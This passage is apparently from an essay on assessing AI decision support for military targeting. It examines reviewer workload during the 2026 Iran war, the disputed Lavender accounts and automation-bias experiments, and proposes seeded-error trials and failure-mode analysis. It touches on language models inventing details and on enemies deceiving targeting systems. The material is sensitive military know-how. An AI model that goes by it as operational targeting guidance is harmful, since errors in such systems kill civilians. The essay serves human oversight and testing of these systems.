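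The figure has changed as others repeated it. Newcastle University (2026) says the corps reduced a team of 2,000 to 20, but the 2,000 belonged to a different operation twenty years earlier. *Kill Chain*, a critical essay on Maven's history, notes that those 2,000 people handled targeting for an entire theatre of war. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a much smaller ratio on a podcast. He said that Maven enabled a tenth as many people to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War, according to Hvylya, citing The Economist. Planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, so both ratios could be right, but the larger one is not a sound measure of how much checking the software makes unnecessary.

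Probasco reports that Army leaders also hoped firing units would one day make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. *Kill Chain* calculates that in a cell of 20, this allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* treats this goal as apparently met, because Admiral Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper's remark was about how long processes take and didn't include a number of decisions.

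### Tempo in the 2026 Iran war

According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports more than 2,000 targets in six days. The administration counted 11,000 by about the 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to Klare. These figures average about 42 targets an hour on the first day and about 14 an hour over each of the longer periods.

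The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, while news organisations documented damage to civilian sites. The counts cannot resolve that dispute, and they are weak evidence of haste. The average of 14 an hour over the whole campaign is slower than the invented cell's 20. Even 42 an hour would require only eleven reviewers if each check took 15 minutes, or fifteen if reviewers spent 70 percent of their time on checks. Real checks may take far longer. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets months before, but the counts also leave out rejected nominations, which took time to check. To work out how long each target got, an outsider would need the number of nominations and the number of reviewers on duty, and neither is public.

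### The disputed account of Lavender

The best-known claim about how long operators spend on each decision concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. One anonymous source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The system was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of cases. According to other testimony, automation had raised the output of the Israeli targeting division as a whole from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Staff felt under pressure to keep up and believed that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

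Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the claim about 20-second checks "likely incorrect". They cite 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. This is a serious objection to treating 20 seconds as an established norm, but it is incomplete, because a commander can set a low confidence threshold and also leave reviewers too little time, and a low threshold makes rushed review more dangerous. Without logs from the system, the 20-second check remains one person's account of their own practice, which other reporting disputes.

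Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that is inherent in the situation and time pressure that is induced, and this distinction is useful whichever account is right. The pressure is inherent when a nuclear missile can arrive less than 30 minutes after launch, because no commander can extend that time. It is induced when superiors expect people to work at the pace of the software. A building that has stood in the same place for years rarely has to be struck within the next nine minutes. For such targets, the way to deal with a long queue is to slow the nominations down, and an assessor should find out who has the authority to do so.

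If reviewers have quotas and their standing depends on how many targets they approve, they lose time and credit when they reject one, so giving them more time may not make them more careful. Assessors therefore need to examine how the unit rates its staff as well as how much time reviewers have for each decision.

### The congressional hearing of September 2026

These concerns reached the US Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that a person's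 approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Their warning is about what approval can achieve, and the arithmetic of utilisation supports it. At 167 percent, if every file is signed, somebody must have cut the checks short. Whether any American unit works at that rate is a separate factual question. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised a letter asking Congress to require "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" before a person approves a target. That standard would need a number for each type of mission before anyone could enforce it.

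Just Security lists higher tempo and scale as a risk to civilians separate from over-reliance on AI. The separation makes sense because the remedies differ. Time pressure probably encourages people to accept a system's advice uncritically. Training can make reviewers less credulous, but even a thoroughly sceptical reviewer can't do 15 minutes of checking in nine minutes.

### A realistic trial

A demonstration with rested volunteers, a steady flow of nominations and the contractor's engineers in the room will overstate what a cell can do. Scarlet Dragon itself brought developers and technicians together with the soldiers, which is a sensible way to build software and a poor way to find out how six tired people manage without help. A trial before deployment should copy the conditions in which the cell will work:

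- Normal staffing. The reviewers come from the actual roster, including recent arrivals and people with other duties, and on some shifts one of them is missing.
- Full tempo. The assessor replays recorded detections at the expected rate, at the highest rate the software can produce, and in surges that nobody announces.
- Full shifts, by day and night. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity*, pooled industrial studies and found the risk of accidents and injuries about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. A two-hour trial after breakfast will miss this, as well as the last hours of a 12-hour shift.
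- Degraded communications. Video drops out, databases respond slowly and the legal adviser is hard to reach. If such delays lengthen a check from 15 minutes to 20, the invented cell's utilisation rises from 83 to 111 percent without a single extra nomination.

During the trial, the assessor should record response times, queue length and which evidence reviewers open, and ask reviewers to rate their workload every few hours. The assessor should also mix known errors in among the nominations to test whether reviewers still catch them as the pace rises. The most informative result is a curve of errors caught against nominations per hour, because the commander can use it to see at what rate reviewers no longer catch enough errors for the review to be of much use.

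The commander should set the limits before seeing the results, and decide what happens when the cell exceeds them. Under a safe rule, a nomination that nobody has checked does not go forward, and the software slows down or holds back new ones. If unchecked nominations can go forward when the queue gets long, review lapses when the cell is busiest.

### Whether automation frees time for hard cases

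Defenders of these systems reply that the software reduces operators' workload. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven's engineers had studied analysts struggling with eight disconnected screens and built tools to "amplify human judgment". CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports a similar argument, that such tools may ease people's mental burden. This is believable because copying coordinates from one program to another is tedious and causes mistakes, and an analyst who no longer has to do it has more time to think.

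Published figures allow a rough check on whether that time went into thinking. Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, estimated that analysis used to take up only 3 percent of analysts' time. If so, software that did all the data gathering would let the same staff handle about 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. Doing the same work with 20 people instead of 2,000, a hundredfold reduction, would leave at most a third of the old analysis time for each target. O'Callaghan's tenfold reduction would leave room for about three times the old analysis time.

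The result also depends on Cukor's off-the-cuff estimate. Another former head of the project, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, according to *Kill Chain*. On that figure, even a tenfold cut in staff would halve the time for analysis. These numbers are all rough, and many of the 2,000 people in 2003 surely did work other than analysis. They do show that a large cut in staff is compatible with closer scrutiny only up to a point, and nobody has published the data needed to tell whether Maven has passed it.

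Checking the software also takes time that people did not spend before. Amoroso and colleagues point out that in nuclear early warning, AI might recognise a launch sooner, but officers would then need extra minutes to confirm it was right. Verification takes up more of the saved time when errors have more serious consequences and the system is more opaque.

Some evidence from before the AI era suggests that slower work can be safer. *Kill Chain* recounts a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the American-led air operations centre in the 2003 Iraq invasion. British officers led some shifts and reconsidered risks more methodically before approving a strike. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. But the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement and may have faced different targets, so pace alone may not explain the difference.

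A military could test the claim that a particular system frees time for hard cases by having the same crew review the same set of cases with and without it. The number of approved strikes should be held constant, because the crew could otherwise use the saved time to approve more strikes. If the claim is true, reviewers using the system should spend longer on difficult nominations and catch more errors among them. In the invented cell, they might spend 10 minutes on each of 200 easy nominations and 40 minutes on each of 40 hard ones, which takes the same 60 hours as spending 15 minutes on every nomination.

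The easy cases must first be sorted from the hard ones. If the software does this using its own confidence score, wrong nominations with high scores will be classed as easy. The trial should therefore count how many of the cell's 12 wrong nominations are among the 200 that get only ten minutes.

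## Over-reliance and under-reliance on the system's advice

Even with enough time, a reviewer has to decide how far to trust the system, and people err by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice when following it would have been right.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a reviewer acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might approve a target nomination that labels a school bus as a troop carrier, or overlook a family in a courtyard because the software drew no box around them. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly distinguishes between a commander who gives too much weight to one target on the screen and a commander who never sees the alternatives.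 Omissions are harder to study because the system gives no advice for a person to accept or reject.

Where the system does give advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The reviewer follows it | The reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is wrong | Error of commission | Correct rejection |
| The advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |

The last cell says "possible" because a reviewer may reject good advice for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in an earlier judgement.

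An assessor needs one measure for each row, because a crew can avoid errors of commission by rejecting everything, which makes it useless, or avoid aversion by approving everything. Aversion can also be dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

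A single acceptance rate does not show how often reviewers accept wrong advice or reject right advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of excessive reliance, one of which is accepting advice more often than the system is right. The invented strike-planning cell receives 240 nominations a shift, of which 228 are correct. Reviewers who accepted 228 at random would, on average, accept 11.4 of the 12 wrong ones, while reviewers who accepted only the correct ones would accept none. Both groups would have an acceptance rate of 95 percent, the same as the system's accuracy, so neither would count as over-reliant under that definition. It is better to calculate over-reliance as a share of the cases with wrong advice and under-reliance as a share of the cases with right advice, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does.

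### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance and under-reliance among future US Army officers. In May 2025 they emailed a survey to 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, and 236 completed it for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten scored rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer and then received advice, supposedly from a team member, which they could follow or ignore. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or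 a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore calculated error rates from the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 percent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent).

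These percentages understate the risk because their denominators are too broad. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, or roughly 519. The figure of 516 therefore seems to cover all rounds with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. Advice was wrong about half the time, so the rate per wrong recommendation should be about double. A regression in the same paper, using only rounds with wrong advice, confirms this. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets still do much better than civilians, but 8.3 percent is the better starting point for estimating how often cadets accept wrong advice.

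The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and conclude that military training did not reduce it. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. A cadet who was right from the start and then received correct advice had no reason to switch, yet seems to be counted as averse in the totals.

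Accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough correction. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion, so they switched in about 29. They had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. At that accuracy, they would have needed the advice in only about 59 rounds, and would have taken it in half of them. Civilians got 52 percent right in the practice rounds, so they would have needed the advice in about 382 rounds and taken it in 78, or a fifth. These figures are only indicative because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, cadets may well have been much better than civilians at accepting corrections, and the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is not secure.

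The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The rates are 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians in the text, but 14 and 23 percent in the descriptive tables. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched about 60 percent as often as civilians in both sets, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

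Cadets responded to an algorithm and a human analyst in almost the same way. They switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 percent). In the experiment, advice labelled "well tested" was wrong just as often as other advice, so a reassuring label can make people more willing to follow bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the label as good calibration, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory.

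The results are encouraging about cadets but are weaker evidence about a targeting cell. Cadets are not serving officers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and mistakes in the experiment hurt nobody. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a tail shape takes no technical knowledge. That is true, but people may still have come to treat advice differently. The experiment could not measure omissions. It also took about 12 minutes and half the advice was wrong, whereas a reviewer in a real cell may see correct nominations for hours before a wrong one.

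### Evidence from the public and from other armed forces

The civilian data come from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores switched answers after receiving an algorithm's advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

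A short introduction to AI could move recruits from wariness to the peak of the curve, which would worry an assessor. The study cannot show that it would, because it compared different people and did not teach any of them about AI. Its main measure, switching answers, also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The top of the curve depends on relatively few people, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

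The largest experiment with military users points towards aversion to the system's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no automation bias.

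Shereshevsky uses this result to criticise legal and ethical scholars who assume that people will defer to a machine. The criticism is fair, and the experiment is much closer to targeting than a quiz about aircraft. But the experiment, as he describes it, compares two sources of information. It shows which source people prefer, and a crew could prefer human analysts while still approving most of a system's wrong nominations. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

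In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found almost no tendency to follow the system's advice or to go against it. In 2024 they showed officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a soldier and asked them to decide whether to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred it and tested another 27 cadets, with the same result.

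With 27 participants, however, a large effect could go unnoticed. For blurred clips of a man in uniform with a rifle, the team's model estimated the chance of a correct decision at 70 percent with no label, 90 percent with a correct label and 87 percent with a wrong one. The cadets also needed help, because people who rely on their own eyes can be as wrong as people who rely on a label. In one series, the cadets often shot a man who was holding an oddly shaped camera.

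These results do not fit easily with the disputed accounts from Gaza of approvals within seconds, which Nadibaidze cites in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*. But an experiment does not refute those accounts. As a reader of Schneier on Security pointed out, a volunteer in a study has no queue or quota and knows that researchers are watching.

Fear of blame may also work differently in a real unit. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who trusts intuition and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the system can claim to have used the best tool available. By contrast, research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that refusing a strike is safer for the reviewer, because people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how superiors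 treat wrongly following the system and wrongly overriding it. An assessor can find out by asking what happened to the last reviewer who rejected a nomination that turned out to be correct.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

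This account overstates Aegis's role. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never designed to identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate sensor data, which people had to interpret. The data contained good evidence of an airliner, including a civilian transponder code and a steady climb.

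Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, traces how the crew came to overlook that evidence. An operator linked the airliner to a military transponder signal, which most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airport. The officer in charge of air defence believed the match because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both civilian and military codes. A sailor checked the timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late from an airport in a different time zone from its destination. The computer had meanwhile reassigned the airliner's track number, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet rather than the airliner.

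The crew disregarded correct information, partly because of other output from the same system. A test of the radar alone would have found nothing wrong. Crowe doubted that the altitude mattered much, since the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and the captain was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Crowe still recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so officers would not have to look back and forth between screens.

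The same incident includes over-reliance. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and concluded it was an airliner. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed its superior radar gave it a better picture.

An assessor can turn this into an exercise for a targeting cell. The data should include a decisive fact on a secondary screen, such as a recent report that a building has become a clinic. The assessor then checks whether this fact reaches the authorising officer before the strike, and whether anyone who notices it keeps quiet because they assume the others already know.

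### Counting wrong approvals

The number of wrong nominations that reviewers pass depends on three quantities:

wrong approvals = nominations × system error rate × acceptance of wrong advice

Suppose that the reviewers in the invented cell accept 20 percent of wrong advice. They then pass 240 × 5% × 20% = 2.4 wrong nominations a shift. If they accept 40 percent at double the load, when utilisation is far above 100 percent, they pass 480 × 5% × 40% = 9.6, four times as many. Over 30 shifts, the total rises from 72 to 288. The authorising officer may stop some of these, but an officer who sees the same screen as the reviewers may have no better grounds for doubt.

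The last term of the formula must be the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept. In the cadet experiment that share was 8.3 percent, which gives the invented cell 1.0 wrong approvals a shift at its normal load. Using the experiment's 3.9 percent figure, which has the wrong denominator, would halve the estimate to about 0.5. Neither estimate is a forecast for a real cell, because recognising aircraft is a different job from checking nominations.

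A matching formula gives the cost of under-reliance:

correct nominations rejected = nominations × (1 − system error rate) × rejection of right advice

If reviewers reject 10 percent of correct advice, the hypothetical cell loses about 23 valid targets a shift. Commanders will notice that loss long before anyone discovers 2.4 wrong approvals, so reviewers are likely to face pressure to accept more of the system's advice.

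The formula also shows why a more accurate system does not always reduce mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the cell's error rate from 5 to 2 percent, but reviewers come to trust the system so much that they accept 60 percent of its wrong advice instead of 20 percent. They then pass 240 × 2% × 60% = 2.9 wrong nominations a shift, up from 2.4 before the upgrade.

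Even diligent reviewers can come to over-rely on the system's advice. At a 5 percent error rate, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each check sees one wrong nomination in about five hours of work. At 1 percent, it takes about 25 hours, or more than two full shifts. Because careful checking rarely finds an error, a reviewer who skims usually gets the same result. The remaining errors may also be the most convincing, if the developers have already removed the obvious ones.

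Reviewers cannot approve more wrong nominations than the system makes, so a sufficiently accurate system is safer even if they accept everything. At a 0.5 percent error rate, the hypothetical cell would receive 1.2 wrong nominations a shift and could approve no more than that. But reviewers who accept everything would add nothing to that safety, and the commander should not count them as a safeguard. After each upgrade, the assessor needs to measure both the software and the reviewers again.

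### Do the proposed remedies work?

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Training can serve either purpose.

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, which offers some support for training. Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI education may explain the difference, but say that they cannot prove it. In their regression, a person's AI background had no significant effect on this error once the model separated cadets from civilians, which casts doubt on that explanation. Selection, practice at working under pressure or the later survey date could also account for the difference. A better test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a crew and compare the two halves on the same nominations.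 The training should probably include the system's actual mistakes, since general knowledge of AI does not show how a particular detector fails.

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the system's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs of this sort, which they call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs promoted independent verification. In their own study, however, participants always answered before seeing advice, and civilians still followed nearly a fifth of the wrong advice, so the method does not eliminate over-reliance.

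In targeting, a reviewer cannot avoid seeing the system's advice, because the nomination is itself advice. The interface can still withhold the label, score and ranking until the reviewer has watched the video and recorded what it shows. An overloaded cell does not have time for this. The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system, because a reviewer who uses the same faulty map will independently reach the same wrong answer.

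Displaying the system's uncertainty has produced better results than most kinds of explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who could see the AI's confidence agreed with it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, and users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Confidence scores help only if wrong answers tend to receive lower scores. This is not the case in the invented cell, where a high score might only reassure reviewers.

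The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people equally willing to act on advice from the system and from human officers, and the study's abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation. *From Text to Trust* found that analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people used it to help predict incomes and reoffending. Kahn and colleagues add that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

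An explanation that reduces aversion may also increase automation bias, because people who trust the system more may accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. If explanations raised acceptance in the invented cell by ten percentage points for both right and wrong advice, the reviewers would approve about 23 more valid targets and 1.2 more wrong ones each shift. A vendor who reported only that explanations had increased trust would have left out the most important number, the increase in wrong targets approved.

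### A seeded-error trial

None of these studies can supply the acceptance rate for a particular cell. To measure it, an assessor can run a seeded-error trial, in which reviewers receive known wrong recommendations mixed with correct ones. The trial should use recorded data on a system with no connection to weapons, so that an error that everyone misses cannot lead to a strike. For the invented cell, it could work as follows:

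1. Build the test set. Investigators establish the truth about past nominations from evidence that the reviewers will not see. They select wrong ones with different causes, such as a misidentified vehicle, an old map or a correct vehicle at the wrong coordinates, and make sure that the files look like all the others.
2. Keep errors rare. Each shift contains 12 wrong nominations among 240. If a third of them were wrong, reviewers would soon become suspicious and catch more than they would at work.
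3. Add omissions. Some correct nominations include something important that the software has failed to mark, such as people sheltering beside a fuel truck. The assessor counts how many reviewers notice.
4. Hide the answers. Reviewers know that a trial is under way but not which nominations are wrong, and neither do their supervisors.
5. Measure what the advice changes. A comparable group reviews the same files without the system's labels and scores. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains, agreement with an AI does not reveal how its advice affected the person. If both groups miss the same error, over-reliance is probably not the cause, and a warning about automation bias will not help.
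6. Repeat the trial at double the load, because the formula needs an acceptance rate for each pace of work.

The assessor reports both how often reviewers accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. If the commander rewards reviewers only for catching seeded errors, they can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Five shifts at the normal load contain 60 wrong nominations and 1,140 correct ones. Suppose that the reviewers catch all 60. It would be tempting to conclude that they never accept wrong advice, but 60 cases cannot show that. If the true acceptance rate is *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

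(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Reviewers who catch all 60 seeded errors could therefore still have a true acceptance rate of about 5 percent. At that rate the cell would pass 240 × 5% × 5% = 0.6 wrong nominations a shift, or about 18 in 30 shifts. To bring the upper limit below 1 percent, the reviewers would have to catch 299 seeded errors in a row, which would take 25 shifts at the realistic rate of 12 a shift. If they accepted three of the 60, the measured rate would be 5 percent but the upper limit would be about 12 percent.

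The limit applies to the crew as a whole and to the kinds of error in the test. Each of the six reviewers would have seen only about ten of the 60 wrong nominations, and a reviewer who caught all ten could still accept 26 percent of wrong nominations in the long run. A commander who wants to know whether a particular reviewer can work alone at night needs a much longer trial of that person.

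## Failure modes in data, models and connected systems

A seeded-error trial tests a crew only against the kinds of error its designers thought to include. To choose these errors, an assessor needs a catalogue of failure modes, the specific ways that data, a model, an interface or an organisation can produce a wrong result. The assessor can compile it by following a nomination from the source data to the officer's screen, asking at each step what could go wrong and which test would reveal it.

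### From the source data to the screen

Target records become outdated when buildings change use. A building correctly recorded as a naval facility in 2012 may since have become a clinic. If 2 percent of such buildings changed use each year (a hypothetical rate), 13 percent of seven-year-old records would be wrong. Software can allow for this only if each record includes the date on which somebody last confirmed it. The date of the last edit is not a substitute, because correcting a spelling mistake resets it. An assessor can measure the problem by drawing a random sample of records, having analysts establish each building's present use from new images and outside sources, and comparing the error rate with the age of the records.

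Labels can also be wrong. If the people who prepared the training images labelled every long shed as a barracks, the model will learn to do the same, and any test that uses their labels will score its mistakes as correct. To find such errors, a second team has to label a sample of the images again without seeing the first team's answers.

In the field, a model may meet conditions unlike its training data, such as snow, smoke or a new type of camera. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers can overlook such a drop if they divide their images at random into a training set and a test set. Neighbouring frames of one video then end up in both sets, so the model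 is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Developers get a more realistic result by keeping a whole region, season or sensor out of the training data and testing on that.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average but too high in some conditions. Suppose an assessor examines 100 detections with a score of 0.9 and finds that 90 are correct, which matches the score. If 50 of them came from clear weather and all 50 were correct, then only 40 of the 50 from fog were correct, and a reviewer working in fog should read 0.9 as 0.8. The assessor therefore has to compare scores with results separately for each condition. A score also applies only to the question that the model answers. For example, a score of 0.99 that a shape is a two-storey concrete building gives no information about who is inside.

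Language models can state a detail that no document contains, a failure that older software did not have. This happens because they compose text from likely continuations, and the invented detail reads as fluently as everything else. Omissions are harder to notice. A summary may drop the word "possibly", leave out the only report that disagrees, or treat three reports as corroboration when all three repeat one source. Reviewers have little chance of rereading the originals at the pace these models allow. Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from around 1,000 to 5,000, according to figures from Katrina Manson cited by GZERO Media (2026).

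An assessor can test the model before deployment on files with known contents. Analysts trace every sentence of a summary to a passage in the files. They ask questions whose answers are not in the files and count how often the model produces an answer anyway. They also plant one contradicting report and check whether it appears in the summary. They run each file several times because the output can vary.

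An enemy will try to cause these failures with decoys, camouflage, false radio traffic or false entries in public databases. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The usual test uses a red team, which plays the enemy and tries to fool the system without warning the crew. If the red team fails, that is only modest reassurance, because a real enemy can watch which strikes go wrong and adapt.

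A display can mislead its users even if the data, models and connected systems behind it are correct. A sharp satellite image from 2019 can look as recent as one from last week. To test a display, the assessor can freeze an exercise, blank the screens and ask the crew how old the image was and when somebody last confirmed what the building in it is for. If half the crew say "this month" about an image from 2019, the display needs a more prominent date.

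A correct fact may also be in a system that the reviewer never sees. Military intelligence services have many databases, some decades old, with different formats and different names for the same site. In a simple test, the assessor enters a harmless, marked correction in every tool where an analyst might record one, and times how long each takes to appear on the reviewer's screen, if it appears at all. It is also worth testing whether a reviewer's rejection of a nomination reaches the source record, or whether the nomination comes back days later because the record was never corrected.

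### Why average accuracy misleads

The invented cell's system is right about 228 of 240 nominations, or 95 percent. Suppose that 20 of the 240 are converted buildings, meaning ones that have changed use. Some of these are still valid targets, such as a barracks that became an arms depot. But six of the 20 nominations are wrong, which is half of the system's 12 errors. The error rate is 30 percent for converted buildings and under 3 percent for the other 220 nominations.

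The system's overall error rate depends on the share of converted buildings among its nominations. If next month's 240 nominations include 80 converted buildings, and the error rates for converted buildings and for other nominations stay the same, the system will produce about 28 wrong nominations instead of 12. Its error rate will rise from 5 to nearly 12 percent without any change in the software.

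A small random trial could miss the problem. Among 60 nominations chosen at random, about five would be converted buildings, and there is a one-in-six chance that the system would be right about all five. The assessor should therefore select extra cases from groups that seem risky. Even 20 cases give only a rough estimate. If the system gets six of them wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 12 to 54 percent. Measuring an error rate of about 30 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 80 cases.

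Once the assessor knows that converted buildings are the weak point, a rule requiring closer checks on them has to use visible signs, such as a record that nobody has confirmed for five years, a new wall in the imagery, or a school on a public map within 200 metres. The cell often won't know which buildings have been converted, and if the system could reliably identify them, it would avoid many of the errors.

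Average accuracy also gives an error about an empty shed the same weight as an error about a full school. An assessor should report separate error rates for the places where a mistake would kill the most people. The assessor must still choose which groups to examine, and a cell could divide its nominations in endless ways, but engineers have methods for narrowing the search.

### Two methods of hazard analysis

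Failure mode and effects analysis dates from the late 1940s, when the US military wrote a procedure for it. A team lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and records the cause, the effect and any existing check. The team then scores, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which can reach 1,000.

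One entry for the invented cell could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | The record of what a building is used for |
| Failure mode | The record still says "military" after the building became civilian |
| Cause | Nobody has to confirm an old record before using it |
| Effect | A strike kills civilians |
| Existing check | A reviewer compares the nomination with the map |
| Severity | 10 |
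| Occurrence | 8 (six cases in 240 nominations) |
| Difficulty of detection | 3, if the reviewer's map is independent of the record |

The risk priority number is 10 × 8 × 3 = 240. A team member then points out that the map takes its labels from the same record, so the reviewer will almost never notice the error. The detection score rises from 3 to 9, and the risk priority number triples to 720. Much of the method's value comes from prompting this kind of discussion.

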